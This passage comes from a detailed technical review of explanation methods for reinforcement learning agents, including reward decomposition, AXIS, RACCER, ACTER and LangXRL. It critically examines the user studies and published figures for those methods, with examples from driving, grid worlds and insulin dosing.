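| Right-hand lane | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| Total | 41 | 34 | +7 |

The agent moves left. Without the row for speed, "Slower" would win 12 to 11, so the expected speed decided the choice. A passenger would see the same numbers drawn as bars.

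The bars show the total reward the agent expects to collect, not how much it gets each time. Suppose an agent earns 8 for every lane change and 5 for every step in the right-hand lane. If it expects two lane changes and ten steps in that lane, the bars show 16 and 50 (ignoring the discount factor). Someone who judges by the taller bar will say the agent cares more about the right-hand lane, though its designers gave lane changes the larger reward.

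In Amitai and colleagues' agents, the decomposition has three parts, one for each rewarded behaviour, and none for crashes. A crash takes 3 points from the agent and ends the run, so an agent that earns up to 8 points at a time loses more from the rewards it misses afterwards than from the penalty. A passenger would probably ask about crashes first, and these bars can't be used to answer that question.

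### Two studies of what people infer

Amitai and colleagues trained three highway agents with different rewards:

| Agent | Changing lanes | High speed | Right-hand lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 5 |

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, and most described their knowledge of AI as low. For each agent, they watched four scenes with an explanation and then compared parts of the reward two at a time, such as whether high speed or changing lanes counted more. They could go back to the explanations while answering, and they earned a small bonus for correct answers.

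In the first study, each person was in one of four groups. After exclusions, 27 people saw plain clips of the agent, 30 saw COViz, 31 saw reward decomposition bars and 27 saw both COViz and the bars. In the second study, 49 people saw all three explanations, each with a different agent, and could compare them.

| Explanation | Correct, study 1 | Correct, study 2 | Satisfaction, study 1 (1 to 7) |
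|---|---|---|---|
| Plain clips | 31% | not tested | 5.40 |
| COViz | 42% | 40% | 4.90 |
| Reward decomposition | 45% | 48% | 5.06 |
| Both together | 64% | 63% | 5.29 |

The combination beat each single explanation in both studies (p < 0.001 for each comparison), while COViz and the bars did not differ significantly from each other. The second study always showed the combination last, so practice could have improved its results. The first study did not have this problem and found nearly the same gap, which makes the result fairly convincing.

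It is less clear whether either explanation helped much on its own. Amitai and colleagues write that both gave better-than-random results, but the main text doesn't state what random guessing would score. If each question had two possible answers, guessing would get 50%, and people who saw COViz or the bars alone did worse than that. If "no preference" was also an answer, guessing would get 33%, and both explanations helped a little. The paper does report a significant improvement over the plain clips (p = 0.002), but doesn't make clear which explanation this refers to. Given the group sizes, the test statistic fits one of the single explanations better than it fits the combination.

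How useful the explanations were also depended on the scene. In a repeat of the study with scenes sampled at random from the agent's driving, all the explanations were useful for informative scenes, with no significant difference between them. For less informative scenes, only the combination did better than chance. This is a problem for passengers, who can't choose which scenes they see.

Combining the two explanations helped most for Agent 1. Amitai and colleagues attribute this to the agent prioritizing lane changes first and being in the right-hand lane second, which are hard to tell apart because reaching that lane requires a lane change. But their own table gives this order to Agent 3, so either the explanation or a label is wrong. The general point still seems right, because a clip of a car returning to the right-hand lane fits both priorities, and the bars can separate them.

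People's ratings of the explanations didn't match how accurately they answered with them. Of the three groups, the one with the plain clips got the fewest answers right and gave the highest satisfaction ratings, although none of the differences in satisfaction were significant. In the first study, people using COViz rated their confidence at 4.04 out of 5 on average but got 42% of the answers right. In the second, 28 of the 49 participants ranked COViz first and 26 ranked the combination last. One called the combination "too confusing for me". A company that chose a display for its cars by customer satisfaction ratings would therefore have picked the one that led to the fewest correct answers.

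Participants named the agent's preferences but did not predict its next action or decide whether to take over, so the studies do not show whether COViz would help a passenger do either. Amitai and colleagues included no engineers in the studies and mention debugging only as a reason to let users choose the alternative action themselves.

### A consequence or a limit

Outcomes and counterfactual states each omit information that the other provides. In the highway scene, a passenger told that the car behind would have braked hard still doesn't know how far back it would have to be for the agent to act differently. If the passenger is told only that 35 metres is enough, they don't know what would go wrong at 15. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, which tested the Space Invaders generator on lay people, states that it does not focus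 on the long-term effects of the agent's decisions.

Outcomes are probably more useful than counterfactual states to an end user who wants to predict how an agent generally behaves. Someone who has seen an agent give up speed several times to avoid making others brake can expect the same at a junction or on a slip road, where a figure of 35 metres for one highway scene is no help. The Pacman studies support this, since forward-looking explanations helped people recognise an agent's goal and most others did not. But a safety driver who has to predict whether the car will pull out in the next two seconds needs to know where the decision switches. No study in this section compared outcomes with counterfactual states on the same agent, so the case for using them for different purposes is based on reasoning.

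An engineer setting a limit needs the switching point, because a requirement such as "never change lanes with a car less than 25 metres behind" constrains that point. To decide what the limit should be, the engineer can look at outcomes by placing a car in the left lane 10 metres behind, then 15 metres and so on, forcing the lane change each time, and recording how hard that car has to brake. Suppose the braking becomes acceptable from 25 metres. If the agent switches at 31 metres, it has 6 metres to spare, but if it switches at 20, it needs retraining. COViz can't currently run this test because it shows only situations that came up while the agent was driving.

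### A language model that questions the simulator

A passenger may prefer an answer in words to clips or bars. Some systems produce one by filling in sentence templates. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents AXIS (Agentic eXplanations via Interrogative Simulation). In this method, a large language model runs experiments in a driving simulator and then writes the answer.

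The method starts from a user's question, such as "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?". A program turns the recorded scene into text that lists the vehicles' positions and speeds, and named manoeuvres such as "give way" with their start and end times. A language model then picks one of four queries. "Add" puts another vehicle into the scene, "remove" takes one out, "whatif" forces a vehicle to carry out a manoeuvre, and "what" retrieves what a vehicle was doing at a given time. The simulator runs the query and returns the new course of events and the parts of the reward, such as time to the goal and jolting. The model writes a provisional explanation and picks another query, for up to ten rounds or until it determines that it has enough information. It then writes a final answer based on all the information gathered.

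In one of the scenarios, vehicle 0 is driving in the right lane when vehicle 1 cuts in from the left and slows down sharply to turn off. Vehicle 0 moves to the left lane. A third vehicle is waiting at the junction. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of the paper, illustrate the loop with these four queries:

| Query | Result | What the model concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Remove vehicle 1 | Vehicle 0 stays in its lane | The lane change was a response to vehicle 1 |
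| Make vehicle 0 keep its lane from step 40 | Both vehicles carry on in the same lane | Staying would have been less safe and less efficient |
| What was vehicle 1 doing at step 40? | Moving to the right lane | It was merging into vehicle 0's lane |
| What was vehicle 2 doing at step 60? | Giving way | It had no influence |

The final answer is that vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1 had blocked its path and slowed it down. The simulator takes 20 steps a second, so step 40 is two seconds into the scene.

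The loop covers both kinds of counterfactual. Removing vehicle 1 changes the situation to see whether the lane change still happens, and forcing vehicle 0 to stay changes the action to see what follows. Gyevnár and colleagues base this on a psychological theory of how people select causes. When a drunk driver hits a tree, people blame the drink rather than the tree, because across similar situations, whether the crash happens depends on whether the driver is drunk. Removing vehicle 1 entirely shows that it mattered but not how close it had to be, so an engineer looking for that distance would have to add cars at a series of distances.

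### Planners at the wheel and a language model as the judge

The vehicles in this experiment followed planners, which search through possible manoeuvres while driving, using A* search or Monte Carlo tree search, rather than learned policies. AXIS should also work on a trained network, because it needs only a simulator in which it can override a vehicle's actions, but Gyevnár and colleagues did not try it on one. Another language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, judged the explanations instead of people, doing all the rating and predicting.

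The test used 22 questions across ten scenarios, and five language models wrote the explanations. Claude 3.5 compared each explanation with an expert's account of the scene and scored its correctness from 1 to 5. Using the explanation and a description of the scene, it also picked the vehicle's goal and its next manoeuvre from four options each. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the language model without a simulator, and the second is for AXIS. The counts were calculated from the published percentages.

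| Model writing the explanation | Correctness, 1 to 5 | Goals right, of 22 | Next manoeuvres right, of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00, 3.23 | 13, 16 | 13, 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64, 3.18 | 11, 16 | 13, 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14, 3.59 | 10, 14 | 6, 14 |
| o4-mini | 3.59, 4.23 | 12, 15 | 13, 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73, 4.00 | 11, 11 | 13, 11 |

Correctness rose for all five models, and goal predictions improved for four. Predictions of the next manoeuvre improved for two models and got worse for three. With no explanation, the judge correctly predicted 56% of the goals and 53% of the manoeuvres, or roughly 12 of 22 in each case, so some of these explanations were no better than none. Most of the differences amount to only a few questions.

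The correctness scores are also biased toward AXIS. It produced one explanation per round, about five on average, and Gyevnár and colleagues counted only the one that the judge had scored highest for preference and correctness combined. The models without a simulator had a single attempt. Picking the best of five attempts would raise the average score even if the simulations added nothing, and a passenger couldn't do it, because identifying the best attempt requires the expert's account.

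Averages over all the rounds avoid this problem. In the first four scenarios, these averages were higher than the score without a simulator in 16 of the 20 combinations of scenario and model. The simulations therefore probably help with ordinary traffic, but less than the headline figures suggest.

In the first scenario, the vehicle moves to the right lane to prepare for a right turn, but the expert account given to the judge describes it moving left. The judge may therefore have marked down correct explanations.

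AXIS did worst in the cases where an engineer would most want help. In one, a car stops at a junction as if waiting to turn, then drives straight on and hits a vehicle that had pulled out in front of it. According to Gyevnár and colleagues, the language models mostly ignored such irrational driving and did not test it, apparently because they assumed that everyone follows the rules. They also struggled when a building or another vehicle hid a car, even though the prompt said this might happen.

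The judge's scoring is another reason to wait for a study with people. The judge often gave low marks for completeness or satisfaction because an explanation left out exact times and distances, although the instructions to the language models had discouraged including them. Gyevnár and colleagues suspect that people would find such details unnecessary. That is plausible for passengers, but an engineer would want the numbers and could get them from the record of queries and results that AXIS keeps for each answer.

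## Counterfactuals that can be reached, and explanations of failures

A passenger might be told that the highway agent would overtake if the left-hand car were 35 metres back. The passenger still wouldn't know whether the agent could get into that situation, or how long it would take. States that look almost the same can be many actions apart, as Gajcin and Dusparic point out, and some have no sequence of actions connecting them.

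In one chess example, a player asks in what position moving a piece from c4 to c8 would be the best move. A method designed for ordinary classifiers returns a board much like the current one, but the player can't use this answer because no legal moves lead to that board.

### Near in features, far in actions

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) defines a distance that counts actions. In an environment without randomness, it is

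$$d^{\star}(s,g) = \inf\{\,T : \text{some sequence of } T \text{ actions takes } s \text{ to } g\,\}$$

which is the smallest number of actions that lead from $s$ to $g$, or infinity if none do.

Imagine an agent that has to shoot a dragon on a grid of five columns and five rows. It can move up, down, left or right, and it can shoot along a row or column if nothing is in the way. The agent is in column 2 of the top row and the dragon is in column 5 of the bottom row. A wall fills column 3 except for a gap in the bottom row. Someone asks why the agent doesn't shoot, and three changes would each give it a clear shot:

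| Changed state | Squares moved | Actions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in column 5 of the top row, above the dragon | 3 | 11 |
| Dragon in column 2 of the bottom row, below the agent | 3 | Impossible, as no action moves the dragon |
| Agent in column 2 of the bottom row, level with the dragon | 4 | 4 |

A search over features picks one of the first two. The third is slightly further away in squares, but the agent can reach it by walking straight down.

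The action distance can also depend on the direction. If the agent can chop down a tree but can't plant one, the board without the tree is one action away, but the distance back is infinite. A sum of absolute changes, like any symmetric measure, is the same in both directions, so it can't match the action distance in such cases.

A counterfactual can correctly describe the policy even if its state is unreachable. An engineer who wants to know whether the agent recognises a clear line of fire might deliberately put the dragon in column 2. Reachability matters more to someone who wants to follow the path, or to know what the agent may do next.

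### Searching through the agent's possible futures

*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) searches for a sequence of actions rather than a state. The sequence $A = (a_1, \ldots, a_m)$ must lead from the current state $s$ to a state $s'$ in which the policy $\pi$ picks the wanted action $a'$. RACCER's answers are therefore "prefactual", meaning that they describe what could still happen ("if you go down four squares, you will shoot") rather than what might have been.

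Three measures score each path, and lower is better for all of them:

$$R(s,A) = m \qquad F(s,A) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(Q(s_i,\cdot)\bigr)[a_i] \qquad S(s,A,a') = 1 - P\bigl[\pi(s') = a'\bigr]$$

$R$ is reachability, the number of actions in the path, rescaled to between 0 and 1. $F$ penalizes paths that the agent is unlikely to take, where $s_i$ is the state before action $i$ and $Q$ is the agent's estimate of the return. $S$ is the chance that the agent won't pick the wanted action at the end of the path. For example, suppose trees can grow back and block the gap in the wall. If the program runs the four-step path ten times and the agent shoots in eight of those runs, $S$ is 0.2.

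Gajcin and Dusparic call $F$ "fidelity", although it concerns only the path. They imagine an agent that can open a door with either a red or a blue key. Telling a user that the agent would have gone to the door with the red key is misleading if the agent always fetches the blue one.

The softmax makes $F$ hard to interpret. If a DQN agent estimates a return of 7 for the best of six actions and 5 for each of the others, the softmax gives the best action a probability of only 60%, although the agent always takes it. A path of three such actions scores $1 - 0.6^3 \approx 0.78$, which looks like a large penalty. $F$ also rises with every extra action, so it partly counts length a second time.

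The program adds up the three measures with equal weights and explores the possible paths as a tree. Each node is a state and each branch an action. In each of 300 rounds, the program walks down from the starting state, tries every action from the node it arrives at, scores the new states and passes the scores back up the tree. At a node $n$, it chooses the branch with the largest value of

$$Q(n,a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(n)}{N(n,a)}}$$

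Here $Q(n,a)$ is the average score of the states below the branch, with its sign reversed so that higher is better. $N(n)$ is the number of visits to the node, and $N(n,a)$ is the number of times the program took that branch. After 100 visits, the square root is 0.3 for a branch tried 50 times and 1.5 for one tried twice, so it favors branches the program has rarely tried. The constant $C$ sets the weight of the square root. At the end, the program discards every state in which the policy doesn't pick the wanted action, and returns the best remaining state.

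### RACCER on the grid and the frozen lake

The dragon comes from one of the two tasks in Gajcin and Dusparic's RACCER experiments. In their version, the agent can chop through the trees and walls in the middle column. Chopping a wall carries a larger penalty than chopping a tree, and both can reappear at random. In the other task, Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a grid to a goal, and on icy squares a move sometimes leaves it where it was. Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with Huber and colleagues' image generator, GANterfactual-RL, for a fully trained DQN agent in each task.

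| | Dragon grid: generator | Dragon grid: RACCER | Frozen Lake: generator | Frozen Lake: RACCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned a counterfactual | 100% | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% |
| Possible under the rules | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Valid | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Reachability, 0 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Chance of missing the wanted action | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

RACCER's validity is perfect because its final filter discards invalid states. If the generator had discarded its invalid states too, it would have kept 58% and 46% of its states, so RACCER would still have answered more questions correctly. The generator's scores in the last two rows are a poor measure of how far away its states were, because the researchers gave a state the worst possible score, 1, whenever they couldn't find it in a tree of up to 20 actions.

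RACCER returned no counterfactual in 123 of 500 cases on the dragon grid. In 80 of these, the query was about an action that a well-trained agent would never take there, such as moving left when the dragon is on the far right. An engineer might find these failures informative if the program distinguished cases where the agent would never take the action from cases where the search ran out of time.

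Engineers more often need to explain agents that work badly, so Gajcin and Dusparic also tested RACCER on agents trained for a tenth of the time. They report that it did about as well as before, which is true of the quality of its counterfactuals. But on Frozen Lake it returned a counterfactual in only 43.5% of cases, down from 80.75%.

### Can people predict the agent better?

Gajcin and Dusparic recruited 153 people online for the user study and kept the 121 who passed attention checks. Of these, 58 saw the generator's counterfactuals and 63 saw RACCER's. Everyone studied two dragon-shooting agents, one that took longer routes with lower penalties and one that hurried and chopped through walls. For each agent, participants saw ten situations with the agent's action and two counterfactual states, one where it would have chopped and one where it would have shot. They then predicted its action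 in ten new situations without explanations.

The RACCER group predicted 76.19% of the actions correctly and the generator group 70.94% (one-tailed p = 0.0185), a difference of about one question in 20. Few studies of counterfactuals measure how well lay people predict an agent's actions, as this one did, but the result doesn't show that reachability produced the gain. About two in five of the generator's counterfactuals on this grid were invalid, so if the study's examples were typical, that group learned partly from false statements about the agent. Comparing RACCER's states with valid but unreachable ones would separate the effect of reachability from that of validity. The study also had no group without counterfactuals, so the generator's counterfactuals may have helped, made no difference or done harm.

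Participants then had to pick which agent would keep costs down and which would finish quickly. The RACCER group chose correctly 53.17% of the time and the generator group 58.62%, but the difference was not significant. Guessing between two agents would give 50%. As in the Pacman study, people learned something about individual decisions but did not get better at choosing an agent.

Participants rated RACCER's explanations as more useful, detailed and complete, but not significantly more actionable (p = 0.0729), even though the method was designed to give people a path they can follow. In the study, participants only made predictions, so they had no path to follow.

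RACCER may also suit a grid better than a highway. Little changes on the grid except the agent's position, whereas every vehicle on a highway moves while the agent takes its three or four actions. A reachable highway state therefore differs from the original in almost every value. A passenger comparing two traffic scenes three seconds apart could have the same trouble as the Space Invaders participants who saw screens from other moments of play.

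### Changing the actions before a crash

After a crash, people want to know what would have prevented it. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) gives an example in which an agent drives into the car in front, and two counterfactual states show it safely in the left or right lane. Another vehicle was blocking the way to the left lane, so the agent could only have moved right, but nobody can tell this from the final scene alone.

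ACTER goes back $k$ steps from the failure (five in the highway task) and searches for a different sequence of actions from there. Someone has to define failure first. Gajcin and Dusparic define it as a collision, but an end user could equally choose driving too fast or wasting fuel. Saulières counts six works that compare an agent's actions with an alternative sequence. Some start from a user's question, and others search for the sequence, as ACTER does.

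Every sequence must pass a validity test. The program replays the episode with the other cars behaving exactly as they did and checks that the crash doesn't happen. Four objectives then rank the sequences that pass:

- proximity, how much the actions differ from the original ones
- sparsity, how many actions differ
- certainty, the share of simulations with different traffic in which the new sequence avoids the crash
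- recency, which favours changes shortly before the failure

When an agent chooses its actions from a short list, such as "Left" and "Slower", proximity and sparsity both count changed actions. They differ only when an action is an amount, such as litres of water.

Recency adds a penalty for each changed action:

$$R(A, A^*) = \frac{2}{k(k+1)} \sum_{i=1}^{k} i \cdot \mathbf{1}\bigl[a_{n-i} \neq a^*_{n-i}\bigr]$$

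where $a_{n-i}$ is the action $i$ steps before the failure and $a^*_{n-i}$ is its replacement. With $k = 5$, changing the last action costs 1/15 and changing the first costs 5/15. The printed formula omits the factor $i$, but without it every change would cost the same, whenever it happened, and the published scores would be impossible.

These objectives conflict, as four invented ways of avoiding one crash show:

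| Change | Actions changed | Recency penalty | Crash avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at the last step | 1 | 0.07 | 60% |
| Brake three steps before the crash | 1 | 0.20 | 85% |
| Brake four steps before and at the last step | 2 | 0.33 | 80% |
| Move right five steps before, then speed up | 2 | 0.60 | 95% |

Braking three steps before the crash is better than braking twice in every respect, so nobody needs to see the option of braking twice. None of the remaining three options is better than another in every respect. A cautious driver may prefer the lane change, and someone who wants the smallest correction will prefer to brake.

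RACCER would combine the objectives into one score and return a single answer. ACTER keeps every sequence that no other sequence beats, and searches for them with the evolutionary algorithm NSGA-II. The search starts with 50 slightly altered copies of the original actions. In each generation it recombines and randomly changes them, sorts old and new sequences by whether others beat them, and keeps the best 50. If it must choose among equally good sequences, it keeps those least like the rest. In the highway environment it runs for five generations.

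Gajcin and Dusparic ran a DQN driving agent 1,000 times and recorded 247 crashes. ACTER found ways to avoid 89% of them. It returned an average of 2.36 action sequences per crash, and these still worked in 85% of simulations with different traffic. Five simpler methods avoided between 15% and 53% of the crashes. They were at a disadvantage because they could change only one action, which they did by picking one important moment and trying random replacements for the action there.

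The best of the simpler methods changed the action the agent was least certain about. In a second task, where an agent waters and harvests a tomato plant, that method prevented no failures, while changing the action the agent was most certain about prevented 90%. This difference might help an engineer diagnose failures. More training could help a driving agent that is unsure of its actions, but a gardening agent's confident mistakes may come from a flawed reward function.

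The published results don't support the claim that ACTER's answers were also the most robust in the tomato task, because certainty is 0.0 for every method that found any answers. Either none of the rescued plants would have survived different weather, or the measurement was faulty.

### Sixty people and nine crashes

To test ACTER on lay people, Gajcin and Dusparic recruited 60 participants online and divided them into two groups. Both groups saw ten crashes with explanations. One group was told which earlier action to change and what the agent should have done instead, while the other was given a "non-actionable" version that identified only the action to change. Participants then looked at new crashes without explanations and said which action to change and how. Nine questions counted toward the score, each with only one correct solution.

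| | Full ACTER explanation | Only the action to change |
|---|---|---|
| Found the action to change | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Said how to prevent the crash | 17.03% | 18.5% |

The extra information made no significant difference, but it made people more confident in their understanding of the agent (p = 0.0342), and they rated the full explanations as more useful, detailed and actionable. Gajcin and Dusparic call this false confidence worrying. A safety driver who overestimates their understanding might take over at the wrong moment or fail to take over when needed. *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, 2025) reports a similar gap for semifactuals, which describe changes that would have made no difference ("even with the other car 25 metres back, the agent would have slowed down"). Users rated semifactuals highly, but they had no significant effect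 on understanding.

The car-crash test was demanding because each explanation showed how to prevent one crash, and participants had to work out from ten examples how to prevent others. They might have done much better if asked about the crashes they had just seen explained. The study therefore shows that ten such explanations don't teach lay people to diagnose new crashes, but not that people can't understand the explanations. Each question also had only one correct solution, so the study couldn't test whether a choice of answers helps people with different preferences, which was the reason for returning several.

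### Who can act on an explanation?

Gajcin and Dusparic use "actionable" for any explanation that says what to do differently, without always saying who would do it. For an end user, an actionable explanation has to identify something the user can do to change the outcome. A safety driver can take the wheel, and a passenger may be able to choose a gentler driving mode. But a passenger who learns that the car should have braked three steps earlier cannot act on this, because the moment has passed and the passenger doesn't control the brakes.

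An engineer has to change the policy, and the advice to brake three steps earlier describes only the behaviour the engineer wants in one situation. The engineer still has to find a reward or training scheme that makes the agent brake there without making it brake everywhere.

Neither user study had participants take over from an agent or repair one. RACCER's lay participants predicted what an agent would do, which may help someone decide when to take over. ACTER's participants, also lay people, diagnosed failures, which is closer to an engineer's work. Gajcin and Dusparic leave open whether the explanations would help experts with debugging.

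### Small corrections to an insulin dose

A patient who sets their own insulin doses, or a doctor who prescribes them, can act on an explanation more directly. Advice such as "Slower" is too coarse for them, because a dose can be any amount. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, look for a sequence of doses that earns more reward than the original and differs from it as little as possible. They measure the difference as

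$$D = \sum_{i=0}^{n} \frac{|a_i - a'_i|}{|a_i| + \delta}$$

where $a_i$ is the original dose at step $i$, $a'_i$ is the new one, and $\delta$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Raising a dose from 0.03 to 0.04 units adds about 1/3 to the distance, while raising one from 0.30 to 0.31 adds only about 1/30. This seems sensible until the original dose is zero. With $\delta$ at 0.001, for example, giving 0.03 units where the agent gave none adds 30. The search would then strongly resist adding a dose the agent had missed, which may be the correction that matters most.

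To find the new doses, Dong and colleagues train a second policy with TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions. This policy receives the usual reward, minus $\lambda D$ at the end of each run. The penalty replaces the requirement to beat the original with a trade-off, in which a larger $\lambda$ penalizes departures from the original more heavily. One policy can produce counterfactuals for a patient's whole history.

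The method can also follow a doctor's rule, such as giving 0.03 units whenever blood glucose falls below 100 mg/dL. The rule sets the dose in those states, and the policy learns doses only for the others. In a one-hour example, the new doses follow this rule and raise the reward from 12.8 to 13.7.

Dong's AIhub summary, *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), reports that the method found better outcomes in "over 50–80%" of test cases, drawn from simulated patients and a spacecraft-landing game. A case counted as a success if any of several attempts earned even slightly more reward than the original run. Where chance affects the result, rerunning the old policy would sometimes succeed too, and Dong and colleagues use such reruns as their baseline. The summary suggests that clinicians or engineers could use the explanations to check an agent against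 safety criteria, but no clinicians, patients or engineers tried them.

### How long an answer takes

The bike-hire study by Gajcin and colleagues tested the adapted generator and three versions of RACCER. One version uses the tree search. The other two use the evolutionary algorithm from ACTER, with "Advance" searching the agent's future and "Rewind" its past. The study used each of the four methods to try to explain 100 of the bike agent's decisions.

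| Method | Time per answer | Features changed | Possible under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 0.0007 s, after about 16 hours of training | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER, tree search | 191 s | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 s | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 s | 59% | 100% |

Each method answered 99% of the questions, but any change of action counted, which made them easier than "why not shoot?" The tree search is slow because it tries every action at every node. The dragon grid has a handful of actions, but the bike task has about 250, since each action combines one of five stations to take bikes from, one of five to send them to and a number up to ten. Gajcin's thesis likewise concludes that the method struggles with large action spaces.

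An engineer investigating a fault can wait three minutes for an answer, or leave the program running overnight. A passenger who wonders why the car just slowed down can't wait even 35 seconds. The generator is fast enough for a passenger, but it would need a filter to remove impossible answers.

Even the sparsest method changed about 12 of the 38 numbers that describe the bike scheme, which is a lot for anyone to compare. The evolutionary versions returned only one answer per question, although they were designed to offer several. All three versions of RACCER also need a simulator that can restart from any chosen moment, and Gajcin and colleagues had to modify theirs to allow this. An engineer can make this change, but an end user depends on the supplier to have made it.

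## Developers and end users testing the same explanation tool

Researchers have mostly tested counterfactual explanations on lay people and only assumed that engineers would benefit too. In *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) gave both groups the same tool, LangXRL. It explains an agent's decisions in sentences such as "I observed a pedestrian is moving rightward, so I brake to avoid the pedestrian", and lets users edit what the agent observed to see how its behaviour changes. Seven developers of deep RL agents and seven end users tried it on simulated driving and on small battles in StarCraft II.

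### What ten practitioners wanted

Before designing the tool, Wu and colleagues interviewed ten people who regularly use explanation methods at work, in fields spanning recommender systems, game-playing agents, wind farms, self-driving cars and RL research. They sorted the interviewees' reasons for wanting explanations into three goals.

One goal is abnormality detection, which means finding individual wrong decisions. Practitioners usually watch the agent and pick out decisions that look irrational. One said it is hard to tell a bad decision from a correct one that is too sophisticated for the viewer to follow.

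Limitation assessment means finding a weakness in the policy as a whole. One practitioner's self-driving car kept hitting other cars in roundabouts. The explanations indicated that it was treating the roundabout as an intersection and failing to find the traffic lights, so the team built a separate module for roundabouts. Another practitioner saw from a saliency map that a StarCraft agent was focusing on useless background. The practitioner suspected a misleading reward and changed the algorithm, which then worked.

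The third goal, end-user support, is to help users understand an agent well enough to trust it appropriately. If a car keeps its speed while a pedestrian is crossing, the person behind the wheel needs to know whether the car has ruled out a collision or ignored the pedestrian.

The roundabout and StarCraft stories are rare accounts of an explanation leading to a repair, but they are recollections, and nobody checked whether the explanations were right. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) give a reason for caution about saliency maps in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They collected 46 claims about agents that researchers had based on such maps, and found further experimental evidence for only three. In the game Breakout, for example, a map highlighted a gap in a wall of bricks, suggesting that the agent had learned to aim at gaps. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks, the highlighting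 did not follow the gap.

The practitioners also had complaints about existing methods, which Wu and colleagues grouped under four names:

| Complaint | What practitioners met | Usual cause | Goals it harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplism | Explanations that repeat what the agent did without saying why | A simpler model imitates the policy | Abnormality detection, end-user support |
| Parochialism | Explanations that work in some situations and fail in new ones | Too little training data, or unrealistic assumptions about the task | Abnormality detection, end-user support |
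| Subjectivism | Explanations that credit the agent with reasoning beyond its abilities | The method learned from explanations written by human observers | Limitation assessment, end-user support |
| Formalism | Explanations too abstract or mathematical to follow | The method outputs saliency maps or diagrams of abstract machines | End-user support |

PDCF's student network is a simpler model of the kind behind the first complaint, although PDCF checks each counterfactual on the original agent.

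All four problems make it harder to support end users, but the interviewees were practitioners, so their account of what end users need is second-hand. One practitioner had shown saliency maps to end users and had to explain every time how the maps worked. Even users who knew how they worked could not see how the highlighted objects affected the decision. The StarCraft developer got a useful lead from a saliency map, probably because someone who knows how the reward works can guess why an agent would attend to the background, then change the reward to test that guess.

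### Hiding one object at a time

LangXRL starts by finding the objects in the picture that the agent receives. An image-recognition network, Mask R-CNN, outlines them. The program then blacks out one object at a time, runs the policy again and measures how much the action probabilities change:

$$I_t^i = D_{JS}\bigl[\pi(\cdot \mid \tau_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \tau_t^{-i})\bigr]$$

Here $\tau_t$ is everything the agent has observed up to step $t$, and $\tau_t^{-i}$ is the same history with object $i$ blacked out of the latest picture. $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities, $P$ and $Q$, with their average $M$:

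$$D_{JS}[P\,\|\,Q] = \tfrac12\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{M(a)} + \tfrac12\sum_a Q(a)\log_2\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}$$

It is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they have no action in common.

Take an invented car that can either brake or keep going. It is approaching a crossing with a pedestrian, a cyclist and a parked van:

| Object blacked out | Brake | Keep going | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
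| None | 90% | 10% | |
| Pedestrian | 20% | 80% | 0.40 |
| Cyclist | 55% | 45% | 0.12 |
| Parked van | 85% | 15% | 0.004 |

For the pedestrian, the average probabilities are 55% and 45%. The two sums in the formula are 0.42 and 0.37, which average about 0.40. The pedestrian therefore has about a hundred times as much influence as the van.

The cyclist scores 0.12 even though the car would most likely brake without the cyclist too. A high influence score therefore doesn't mean that the object decided the action, whereas a valid counterfactual state has to change the action. Objects that do matter can also score low. If two pedestrians cross side by side, hiding either one leaves the other in view, so the car still brakes and both score close to zero. LangXRL might then give the cyclist as the reason for braking. Wu and colleagues suggest listing every cause above a threshold in future versions,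 but the list would still leave out the pedestrians unless the program also hid objects in pairs.

Psychologists call this kind of reasoning a "subtractive counterfactual", according to *Explaining by Removing* (2020). It removes something to see whether it mattered, but doesn't search for the smallest change that would alter the decision. Hiding a car, like the "remove" query in AXIS, can show that the car mattered but not how near it had to be. Removal is quick because it takes one run of the policy per object, and it suits a passenger who asks what their car braked for. With LangXRL, an engineer can look for the distance by trial and error, editing the recorded information and seeing what the agent does. However, Wu and colleagues found that some participants did not know how to use this function effectively.

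Blacking out an object such as a pedestrian also differs from removing it from the scene, because it leaves a black patch in the object's shape that the agent may never have seen in training. Atrey and colleagues warn that a network's output may not be meaningful for images the game could never produce. Wu and colleagues had simulators for both tasks, so they could have removed the pedestrian in the simulator and rendered the scene again, much as AXIS removes a vehicle.

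### From influences to a sentence

An agent's decision can depend on something that happened several steps earlier. LangXRL therefore builds a graph with one layer for each time step and one node for each object. It links an object to another object in the next layer if the first object's influence on the second exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road, a van brakes for the pedestrian, and the agent behind the van then brakes. The link from the pedestrian to the van has a weight of 0.5, and the link from the van to the agent has a weight of 0.3. The agent also sees the pedestrian directly, which is represented by a link of 0.4 to the pedestrian's own node in the next layer and a link of 0.1 from that node to the agent. LangXRL treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow from the pedestrian to the agent. The route through the van can carry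 0.3 and the direct route 0.1, so the pedestrian's total influence is 0.4, four times its influence through the direct route alone.

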